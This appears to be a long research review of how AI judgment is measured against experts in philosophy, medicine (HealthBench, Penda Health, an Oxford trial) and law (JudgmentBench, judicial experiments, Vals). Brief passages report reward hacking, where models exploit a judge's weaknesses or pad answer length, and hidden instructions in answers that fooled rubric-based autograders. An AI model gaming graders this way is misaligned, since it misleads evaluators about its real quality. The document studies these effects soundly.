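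They repeated the training with five different splits of the data, each time testing the model on critiques it had not seen, and it improved in all five. On average it closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Opus 4.8, and it often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer training seemed to help more. On one split, the ranking error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0758 after three passes through the training data, and to 0.0532 after twelve passes, although the longer run used only 262 critiques instead of 343. The researchers tried twelve passes on that split only, so the last figure is preliminary.

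Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. On one test set, the experts gave 58 critiques by language models a rating of 0.1 or lower. The original Qwen model gave these an average of 0.72 and rated 29% of them at 0.9 or above. After training, it rated none of them that high. The original model also overrated weak critiques by humans, giving 42 of them an average of 0.62, but it rated only 10% of those at 0.9 or above.

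The model was probably misled partly by fluent, confident prose of the kind that it writes itself, but the way the researchers built LMCA may also have contributed to its errors. They used automated judges to select many of the model-written critiques, and some entered the dataset because those judges overrated them. Weak critiques in LMCA are therefore more likely than usual to be ones that models overrate. The researchers think this effect was fairly weak, since nobody chose the critiques to fool this particular model.

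The trained model may also have learned to judge critiques by their style. In the 2025 version of LMCA, model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, so a model could do well by recognising who wrote a text and ignoring its argument. To test for this, the researchers had the critiques reworded and also translated into Mandarin. The trained model kept its advantage over the original model on the reworded critiques. In Mandarin, it did worse than the original model on two of the five divisions after three passes, but in the longer training run its error fell to 0.0547, almost the same as in English.

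These results make it unlikely that the model merely memorised turns of phrase. They do not prove that it follows the arguments, because some superficial features survive both rewording and translation. For example, a critique that makes only generic complaints will remain generic in any language. The model would often be right to mark it down, but doing so takes much less understanding than seeing why Aunt Dahlia's first premise contains no "ought".

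The researchers hope to use such a judge to train other models to write better arguments, by rewarding them for arguments the judge rates highly. They expect a major difficulty to be reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses without reasoning any better. A proof checker could expose this in mathematics, but in philosophy people would have to read and rate the new arguments themselves.

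## Clinical judgment, tested by physicians and by patients' outcomes

Medical advice, unlike philosophical argument, can be checked against what happens to patients. But outcomes take time to collect, and a patient may recover despite bad advice, so most tests of language models in medicine still rely on physicians' opinions of what the models write. A few studies have followed patients, or people playing patients, and the models' advantage is much harder to find in those studies.

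### From physicians' criteria to a score

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 and built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model has to write the best reply it can to the user's last message in each, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some of the conversations are synthetic and others come from people who were trying to make models fail. Each conversation has its own rubric, with about ten criteria on average and 48,562 different criteria in total.

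A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones penalise things that an answer should not contain. The score for one conversation is:

score = points earned, minus penalties / all the positive points available

Suppose a parent asks about a feverish six-week-old baby, and the rubric gives 8 points for telling the parent to take the baby to a doctor the same day, 5 for asking whether the baby is feeding, 3 for plain language, and −6 for suggesting aspirin, which is dangerous for infants. A jargon-filled answer that meets the first two criteria but also suggests aspirin gets 8 + 5 − 6 = 7 of 16 possible points, or 44%. An answer that only tells the parent to take the baby to a doctor that day gets 50%.

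The two scores are uncomfortably close. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose a harsher rule for Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark. An answer with any listed safety-critical error earns nothing, so the aspirin answer would get 0. HealthBench's rule gives more credit for partly good answers, but its averages can hide an occasional dangerous one.

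The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* gives the launch scores, 0.60 for OpenAI's o3 model and 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers. In the first round, with models from September 2024, physicians could improve the models' answers by editing them, but the answers they wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from o3 and GPT-4.1 were scoring higher than the physicians'.

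### Checking the autograder

Physicians could not grade every answer from every model against 48,562 criteria, so OpenAI used GPT-4.1 instead. To check its grading, OpenAI had physicians grade a sample of the answers and compared GPT-4.1's grades with theirs.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed these data in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. In each of 29,511 cases, usually two physicians judged whether one answer met one criterion. The 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts and disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

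OpenAI measured how well the grader's verdicts matched the physicians' with a statistic called macro-F1. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. A second F1 score does the same for "not met". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, so both verdicts get equal weight even when one is much more common, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains.

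In HealthBench, 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a program that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1, the autograder, scored 0.709. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the subject of the conversation, so the autograder agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves.

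However, the check covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer asks for missing information. It left out the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Those may well be easier to grade, since checking whether an answer names a particular drug takes less judgment than deciding whether it is suitably cautious.

Results from Med Evidence Bench support this guess. Its criteria are specific, and physicians linked the medical claims in them to passages in guidelines or textbooks. On 1,296 verdicts, the benchmark's autograder reached a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the majority vote of three physicians. Individual physicians averaged 0.904 against their colleagues. Agreement was weakest for criteria about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, which require the most judgment.

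### HealthBench Professional

The original HealthBench consists mostly of questions the public might ask. In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own work: consulting on a case, writing documents and researching the medical literature. OpenAI started with 15,079 conversations between physicians and its models and kept 525.

OpenAI chose hard cases for its test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians were looking for the models' weaknesses in about a third of the cases, and the most difficult conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. Physicians also wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and web access.

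| Source of the answers | Score | Compared with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | 15.3 points higher |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | 4.4 points higher |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | 3.3 points higher |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 2.5 points higher |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | 2.2 points higher |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | 0.1 points higher |
| Physicians | 43.7 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | 7.6 points lower |

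ChatGPT for Clinicians is GPT-5.4 in a workspace that can search medical sources. The 11-point gap between the first two rows therefore comes from the product built around the model, or from how well that product suits the benchmark.

A later result also depends on such additions. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a system that looks up medical sources, sends each case to a general or specialist reasoning module, and then checks and shortens the answer. The system uses Google's Gemini models and scored 62.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had scored 43.8. Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, which sells the system, and they accept that its lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians is within the margin of error.

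### What it means to outscore the physicians

The physicians earned less than half the points on criteria written by other physicians. The score measures how much of those criteria their answers covered, so it doesn't show that more than half of what they wrote was wrong. Someone answering a colleague's question tends to leave out what the colleague already knows. When OpenAI released the first HealthBench, it noted that physicians do not normally write chat-style answers to medical questions.

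The models may still have given better answers, with points that an individual physician would have missed. In 355 of the cases, three physicians independently listed the sources that a good answer should cite, and ChatGPT for Clinicians cited them more often than the physicians who wrote answers did. A model with a search tool can always look up a rare drug interaction that a tired specialist may forget.

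Length is the most obvious rival explanation, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when training rewarded a model for meeting HealthBench criteria, its average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by telling two models to be concise or detailed. Scores rose by about 5.8 points for every thousand extra characters. (Their models answered in Chinese, which fits much more into a thousand characters than English does, so the figure can't be carried over to HealthBench.)

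To correct for this, HealthBench Professional deducts about 2.9 points for every thousand characters beyond 2,000. When TietAI cut its average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, the deduction should have shrunk by 4.7 points, but the score rose by only 1.1, apparently because the shorter answers lost about 3.6 points' worth of content that the rubrics rewarded. The extra length had earned TietAI points, but fewer than the penalty deducted. Length is therefore a weaker explanation for the results of HealthBench Professional than for those of the original HealthBench, which had no such penalty.

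The choice of tasks probably worked against the models, because physicians looked for questions that models handled badly, without a similar search for questions that physicians handle badly. This should have handicapped OpenAI's models especially, since those were the models the physicians were trying to make fail. On the other hand, every task in the benchmark can be completed by writing a reply, which leaves out other parts of clinicians' work, such as examining patients, noticing that someone looks ill, and finding out what the patient forgot to mention.

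The scores are also imprecise. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate a standard error of about 2.3 points for their system. If the other scores are about as noisy, the difference between two of them has a standard error of around 3.3 points, or somewhat less because everyone answered the same cases. GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead over the physicians could therefore easily be luck, but the 15.3-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians is too large to be explained that way.

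Scores also depend on the test procedure. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user follows up on an earlier answer, for example by asking for it in a table. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that a commonly used test program gave the model only the last message, and that restoring the earlier ones raised their score by about 6 points, which is more than GPT-5.4's lead over the physicians.

Finally, OpenAI selected the tasks, designed the scoring, supplied the grader and makes the product that came first. The grader, GPT-5.4, graded its own answers as well as the physicians'. Grading one criterion at a time leaves less room for bias than grading on overall impression, and a system built on Google's models did very well under the same grader. But that system scored 3 points higher when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the grading. Nobody outside OpenAI can regrade the rest of the table until the company publishes the individual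 answers, which Cruz and Rey-Blanco have asked it to do.

Based on these numbers, I think OpenAI's GPT-5.4 alone was roughly level with the physicians, while its ChatGPT for Clinicians really did write more complete answers.

Neither result shows that a model is better at caring for patients. The same caution applies to office work, where graders sometimes prefer models' output to professionals'.

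### Spotting a problem and knowing what to do

Other benchmarks suggest that models are much better at some parts of clinical judgment than at others. Med Evidence Bench tests the same ten systems at three levels. On multiple-choice questions about guidelines, all ten scored between 97.5% and 99.7%. When a short case stated the clinical question and supplied the necessary facts, scores ranged from 29% to 66%. On real laboratory reports, where the model had to notice for itself what was wrong, scores ranged from 18% to 45%.

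On the laboratory cases, the systems earned an average of 77% of the points for picking out the relevant findings, but only 16% of those for recommending the right next steps. They earned 17% for matching the findings to published evidence, though that figure is harsh because an answer had to name a supporting source and the prompts had not asked for one. Zhao and colleagues did not give the test to physicians. Since physicians scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, it would be rash to assume that they would have done well on this test.

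*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult cases written by clinicians. The clinicians weighted each grading criterion from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones.

One case concerned a woman with severe asthma who was pregnant with twins and had pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Labetalol is a standard treatment for pre-eclampsia, but it can narrow the airways. The clinicians wanted an answer that assessed how severe and how well controlled the asthma was, then weighed that risk against the danger of leaving the blood pressure untreated. All three models instead applied a fixed rule that asthma rules out labetalol.

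The study is too small to support firm conclusions. It had only ten trivial criteria, and it included only cases on which the three models averaged below 60%. The pregnancy case accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model missed. Without it, all three models missed the same 22 of 70 critical criteria, or 31%, instead of 51%. Still, the pattern is a reason to look at which criteria an answer meets, because a total score does not distinguish an answer that misses the decisive point from one that misses several minor ones.

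### A test that uses the whole panel's answers

Medical educators used the script concordance test to assess judgment under uncertainty long before language models existed. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) lists it among the tools designed for human learners. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds one new piece of information. The test-taker rates how much this information supports or weakens that option, usually on a scale from −2 to +2.

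A panel of experts answers the same questions, and the spread of their answers becomes the key. The credit for an answer is the number of experts who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose that of ten experts six choose A, three choose B and one chooses C:

- A earns 6/6 = 1
- B earns 3/6 = 0.5
- C earns 1/6, or about 0.17

An answer that no expert chose earns 0. The method gives partial credit for a defensible minority view, so it doesn't count four of the ten experts as wrong.

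It also shows how someone can outscore experts without having better judgment. On this question, a randomly chosen panel member would score 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77, on average, while anyone who guesses the most popular answer would score 1. Over a long test, a model that had only learned what physicians usually say could beat nearly every member of the panel.

*Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy et al., NEJM AI, 2025) compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). The models answered 750 script concordance questions, which involve rating how much a new fact should change a clinical judgment. The best model, o3, scored 67.8%, and GPT-4o scored 63.9%. Models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but fell short of senior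 residents and attending physicians. They chose the extremes of the scale too often, as if each new fact were almost decisive.

The same model, o3, had outscored physicians on HealthBench a few months earlier. A model can raise its HealthBench score by mentioning everything that might matter, while a script concordance question gives credit only for judging how much one fact should matter. The models of 2026 may do better, but the comparison shows that a lead over physicians on one kind of test need not carry over to another.

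Ismail and colleagues report a similar result from ER-Reason, a benchmark that uses emergency department records and questions in the style of the script concordance test. Models became less accurate as evidence about a patient accumulated. Models trained to reason at length were not reliably better than the others, much as in the 2025 results on philosophical arguments.

### When physicians disagree

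A script concordance test uses disagreement among experts in its scoring. Most medical benchmarks treat the majority vote as the truth, which can make a weak model look like an expert.

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain why with a simple model. If 60% of physicians give the majority answer to a certain kind of yes-or-no question, another physician with the same training will match that answer, and so be scored correct, about 60% of the time. A coin flip would be correct 50% of the time. On questions where 90% of physicians agree, the physician's expected accuracy rises to 90%, while the coin's stays at 50%. Experts therefore score only slightly better than chance on a benchmark full of contested questions.

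They tested this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labelled each image to set the reference standard, and three others had taken the test. Where the five were unanimous, the other three agreed with them about 95% of the time. Where the five had split three to two, the other three matched the majority 63% of the time, close to the predicted 60%.

One task was to spot support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. On images where the panel was unanimous, the radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98, and both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 were more than 22 points behind. Where the panel was split, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models stayed at around 0.76. The models therefore seemed to beat the radiologists only on the split images, where the answer key was least meaningful. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, so that contested cases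 do not hide failures on clear ones.

Physicians disagree on many HealthBench cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. For instance, one physician may assume that a patient with a headache is otherwise healthy, while another wants the answer to consider that she might be pregnant. When medicine itself had no settled answer, they split in 13.4% of cases, about as often as when there was no uncertainty. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they graded, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

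Better-specified conversations might therefore reduce the disagreement only slightly, since missing information accounted for about 3% of the variation. Most of the rest remains unexplained. Some of it may arise because the same person judges the same case differently on different occasions. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked twice at the same borderline breast biopsies and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

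Clinical judgment is especially difficult to check in psychiatry. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, clinicians' agreement on a diagnosis of major depression had a kappa of only 0.28, even though they used structured criteria. If clinicians agree so little on whether a patient is depressed, a single psychiatrist's rating of a chatbot's reply to that patient is a weak reference standard.

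### Fewer errors at Penda Health

Jiang and colleagues caution that a rubric score is not direct evidence that a model benefits patients. Getting that evidence requires testing the model in a clinic.

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool called AI Consult. The tool used GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal based on the severity of any problem it found. The clinician still made the decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics.

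Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. This is stronger evidence than any benchmark score because the patients were real and the clinicians had to decide whether to act on the advice. But the error counts still depend on the reviewers' opinions, and the reviewers relied on the written record. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was.

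Among patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The tool may still have helped. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement changes few outcomes. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8%, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Physicians' reviews can detect a change in care with far fewer visits, which is a good reason to use them, but they cannot show how many of the errors would have harmed anyone.

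### Laypeople with a chatbot

Penda's clinicians could recognise bad advice and knew what to put in their notes. Members of the public often lack both skills, and an Oxford-led trial shows that this matters a great deal.

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

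When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models' knowledge was lost in the conversation because participants left out important symptoms and did not always pick out the right condition when a model suggested several. A benchmark such as HealthBench would miss most of these problems because it uses prewritten user messages and stops once the model has replied.

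The trial was limited by its use of invented situations, in which nobody's health was at stake, and by its reliance on physicians to decide which answers were right. The models are also old now, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users. Finding out would take another trial with real users, because even a perfect score on the written descriptions would have been a poor predictor of what the participants went on to do.

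## Legal judgment, compared with lawyers' ratings and judges' decisions

Courts publish their decisions, but a ruling is itself the opinion of a legal expert. It therefore can't check legal advice independently of expert opinion, as a patient's recovery can check medical advice. If a model predicts that a client will lose and the client does lose, the prediction matches the judge's decision, but the judge may have been wrong, and an appeal only adds the opinions of more judges.

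### Why legal work is hard to score

In 2024, an insurance dispute in a US appeals court raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes how one judge put the question to an AI model and found its answer helpful, although the case was decided on another point. Good lawyers could argue for either answer to the trampoline question.

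The right answer in one state may be wrong in another, and a court sometimes has to decide first which state's law applies. Even routine drafting takes judgment, because a lawyer who rewrites a contract clause in the client's favour has to guess how much the other side will accept.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why whether a lawyer's side won is a poor measure of a written argument. A strong brief can lose because the client's facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, and a weak brief can win when the law clearly favours its side. Most tests of legal work therefore rely on lawyers' opinions, and *JudgmentBench* compares two ways of collecting them.

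### Scoring answers and comparing them

Yang and colleagues recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers judged answers to 30 tasks typical of large US firms, such as explaining to a client what a merger agreement forbids before closing or drafting questions for potential jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers.

For half of their tasks, the lawyers scored three answers one at a time against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. For the other half, they compared three answers in pairs and chose the better of each pair. Both methods covered all 30 tasks, but no lawyer used both on the same task.

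To compare the methods, the researchers needed to know in advance which answers were better, so they instructed Claude to write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The instructions covered analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

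Their main measure is a rank correlation, calculated for each task after pooling all the lawyers' judgments. With three levels and no ties, it can take only four values:

- 1 if the order is right
- 0.5 if two neighbouring levels have changed places
- −0.5 if the top level has fallen to the bottom, or the bottom one has risen to the top, with the other two still in order
- −1 if the order is reversed

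Random orders score 0 on average. The comparisons averaged 0.908, about the same as putting five tasks in six in the right order and swapping two neighbours in the sixth. The rubric scores averaged 0.150, not much better than random. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, against 4.7 minutes to score one answer.

The figure of 0.908 pools many comparisons, and individual lawyers were less discerning than it suggests. In a single comparison, they preferred the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. With rubrics, the higher-level answer got the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling raises the figure because each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task, and if each is independently right two times out of three, the majority will be right more than nine times out of ten.

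Pooling helped the rubrics much less, because it can't correct a rubric that ranks answers in a different order from the intended one. In about three-quarters of the researchers' comparisons of two levels on one criterion, both answers earned the same points. A criterion such as "mentions the filing deadline" cannot separate two memos that both mention the deadline, even when only one explains what happens if the client misses it. Lawyers who happened to score the same answer also agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.442.

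### What the intended order assumes

These results favour comparisons only if the "excellent" answers really were better. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of creating differences in quality and judged this one realistic. GPT-5.4 also chose excellent answers over good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good ones over intermediate ones in 67 of 100. The researchers avoided more obvious differences because those would have made the comparisons too easy.

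However, the levels also differed in length. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and the longer answer came from the higher level in 99.3% of the comparisons. Always choosing the longer answer would therefore have matched the intended order far better than the lawyers did.

To investigate this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the rewritten one had about 3,000. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs, but after the rewrite they preferred it in only 43.7%.

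The two figures average 57.0%. This is how often lawyers would choose the excellent answer if length favored neither answer, assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. On that assumption, about two-thirds of the lawyers' original edge over a coin toss was associated with length, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 94%.

The lawyers may have preferred longer answers for reasons other than length itself. A longer memo may cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker answers may have improved them. Lawyers were also no more likely to prefer the longer answer when the difference in length was very large. Still, the result makes 0.908 weak evidence that comparisons detect legal quality. Length also helped answers earn rubric points in medicine, so it can affect both methods.

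Another reason to doubt that the result would hold for ordinary legal work is that the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real memos are often thorough but unclear, or analyze one issue well and omit another. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, makes this criticism and adds that rubrics are good at recording which issues an answer covers. It also notes that nobody had validated the JudgmentBench rubrics against graded answers. Better rubrics might have done much better, though the question of who should write them comes up again with financial and office work.

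Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, supplied the tasks and rubrics, and the data company Snorkel AI supplied 40 of the lawyers. Both companies supported the study, and each employs one of its nine authors, while the other seven work at Stanford. The result does not make Harvey's rubrics look good, so the company's involvement gives little reason to distrust the finding.

### Giving reasons for a grade

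A comparison records which answer is better but not why. That may be enough for ranking two models, but a student who fails a law exam is entitled to a fuller explanation than that other students wrote better answers. A rubric shows where the student lost marks, so someone else can check each deduction. *SoK* points out that legal graders have a duty to give reasons, and that even the bar exam is moving towards grading against stated criteria.

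Comparisons and rubrics can be used together. *SoK* reports that on US law exams, an automated judge that used the rubric to compare answers with each other did as well as one that scored each answer separately. A lawyer could choose the better of two memos and then give a reason under each criterion, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Yang and colleagues value the time their lawyers spent at about $48,500. *PLawBench* (2026), a rubric-based test of legal consultation, case analysis and drafting, used an autograder instead. Three legal experts graded a sample of answers, and the model whose scores correlated best with theirs was chosen as the autograder. But if human lawyers' rubric scores are a poor guide to quality, the scores of a model that closely reproduces them will be too.

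In JudgmentBench, all eight autograders recovered the intended order better through comparisons than through rubrics, but they did not always rank the levels as the lawyers had. GPT-5.4's rankings had an average correlation with the lawyers' of 0.375 for comparisons and 0.200 for rubrics. Its rubric results were worse because it deducted points for errors and irrelevant material, which offset the extra points that better answers earned.

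Automated graders can also be tricked. According to *SoK*, attacks that hid instructions in an answer succeeded against rubric-based graders 56.9% of the time, on average. Graders that compare answers resist some of these attacks better, but they can favour whichever answer comes first.

### An appeal heard by judges, students and GPT-4o

Researchers can give a model a case that real judges have decided, instead of asking lawyers to rate the model's work. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) did this with GPT-4o, using an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for US federal judges.

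In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave judges an appeal from the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, in ways that had no legal relevance, and whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision or went against it. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions and had 55 minutes to read the materials and decide.

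The precedent had no detectable effect on how the judges ruled, but they upheld the decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) later compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite law schools. Unlike the judges' decisions, the students' decisions followed the precedent and showed little sign of sympathy.

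GPT-4o behaved like the students, even when Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, describes prompts that asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule or told it to consider sympathy. It still followed precedent, and when it acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

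With only about 16 judges on each side of a comparison, the margin of error can be as large as 35 percentage points. An effect of 45 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the precedent could have had a sizeable effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

### Whether the model or the judges made the mistake

Consider two imaginary judges, one who always follows precedent and one who decides only by sympathy:

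| The precedent favours | Defendant | Follows precedent | Follows sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | Upholds | Upholds |
| Upholding | Sympathetic | Upholds | Overturns |
| Overturning | Unsympathetic | Overturns | Upholds |
| Overturning | Sympathetic | Overturns | Overturns |

Precedent and the judge moved by sympathy agree in two of the four versions. A model that always follows precedent therefore scores 100% when measured against precedent, but 50%, no better than chance, when measured against that judge. Real judges are less extreme, but a researcher still has to choose a reference standard before calling either the model or the judges wrong.

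Posner and Saran think GPT-4o did worse than the judges. In passages of their paper quoted in Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U*, they argue that the judges' apparent weakness is really a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. They also argue that since GPT-4o resembled the students, it must be worse than the professional judges unless students are better at judging than professionals.

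That argument depends on judges improving with experience, which is uncertain. In Shanteau's account of expertise, court judges are among the professionals who gain relatively little from experience, and the main check on their rulings is the opinion of a higher court. The students could have been better than judges at this task and still be much worse at running a trial.

The case against the judges is that sympathy for a litigant isn't supposed to count. Judicial oaths require judges to set aside their feelings towards the parties, as *Heart Versus Head* (2015) points out. If the judges had thought the defendant's character justified departing from the law, some might have said so in their written reasons. Cynthia Norton, a chief bankruptcy judge, tells Rapoport that when the law compels her to set a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". Her account may be accurate, but it describes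 how she means to decide, and the experiment suggests that judges' stated reasons can be incomplete.

The precedent was weak, so a judge could reasonably have declined to follow it. It is harder to defend overturning the decision for a sympathetic defendant but upholding it against another because of facts with no legal relevance. On that point, the judges seem to have done worse than GPT-4o. But a model that always applied the rules would not necessarily be a good judge, because some cases call for an exception.

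A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that sympathy sways judges. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. They varied the law, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A rule is specific, like a speed limit, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves more to the judge. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

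In an April 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said that AI models had also handled a case about which state's law applies. He said the models applied the governing rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Misreading the facts is clearly an error, but where the law gives judges discretion, a decision that differs from the textbook answer may be legitimate.

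Posner suggests that the models behave this way because they learn law from published opinions, which contain what he calls the "official story" but not everything that influenced the judges. If he is right, a model could resemble judges closely in its written reasoning but much less closely in its decisions.

Irrelevant factors can sway models too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A person's prestige swayed the models less than it had swayed human participants, but the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because that person has been wronged. Their answers also varied from run to run. The finding that sympathy didn't sway GPT-4o in one war crimes appeal therefore doesn't show that models in general will ignore legally irrelevant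 factors.

### Tests with a lawyer baseline

None of these experiments shows whether a model does a lawyer's everyday work as well as a lawyer. JudgmentBench can't, because a model wrote every answer. Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, has run tests in which lawyers and AI products do the same tasks.

Vals produced its first legal report with Legaltech Hub and a group of law firms, and published it in February 2025. According to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), the firms created more than 500 samples of legal work, and Vals graded the results with an automated system. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the lawyers used for comparison came from Cognia Law, an alternative legal service provider.

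Harvey's product did best. It attempted six of the seven tasks, beat the lawyers on four and matched them on one, preparing chronologies. It scored 94.8% at answering questions about documents. The lawyers did better at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, scoring 70.1% against 55.2% for Vecflow's Oliver, the only product that attempted the task. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) quotes the report's explanation that such research takes several steps, each of which depends on the results of the previous one.

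A second report, in October 2025, covered legal research. Vals AI's *Industry Reports* describes how Vals put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. A US law firm supplied the lawyers, who worked without generative AI. All four products beat the lawyers, and LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the products' scores were within four points of one another. On these questions, therefore, specialist legal software added little to what a general chatbot could do.

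The results probably make AI products as a group look better than they are, because companies that expected to do badly had reason to stay out, an option the lawyers did not have. In the first test, vendors picked which tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew from most of its tasks after the report was written, according to a syndicated article on Xira. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that the timing had not worked. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part in the second test but kept its results private.

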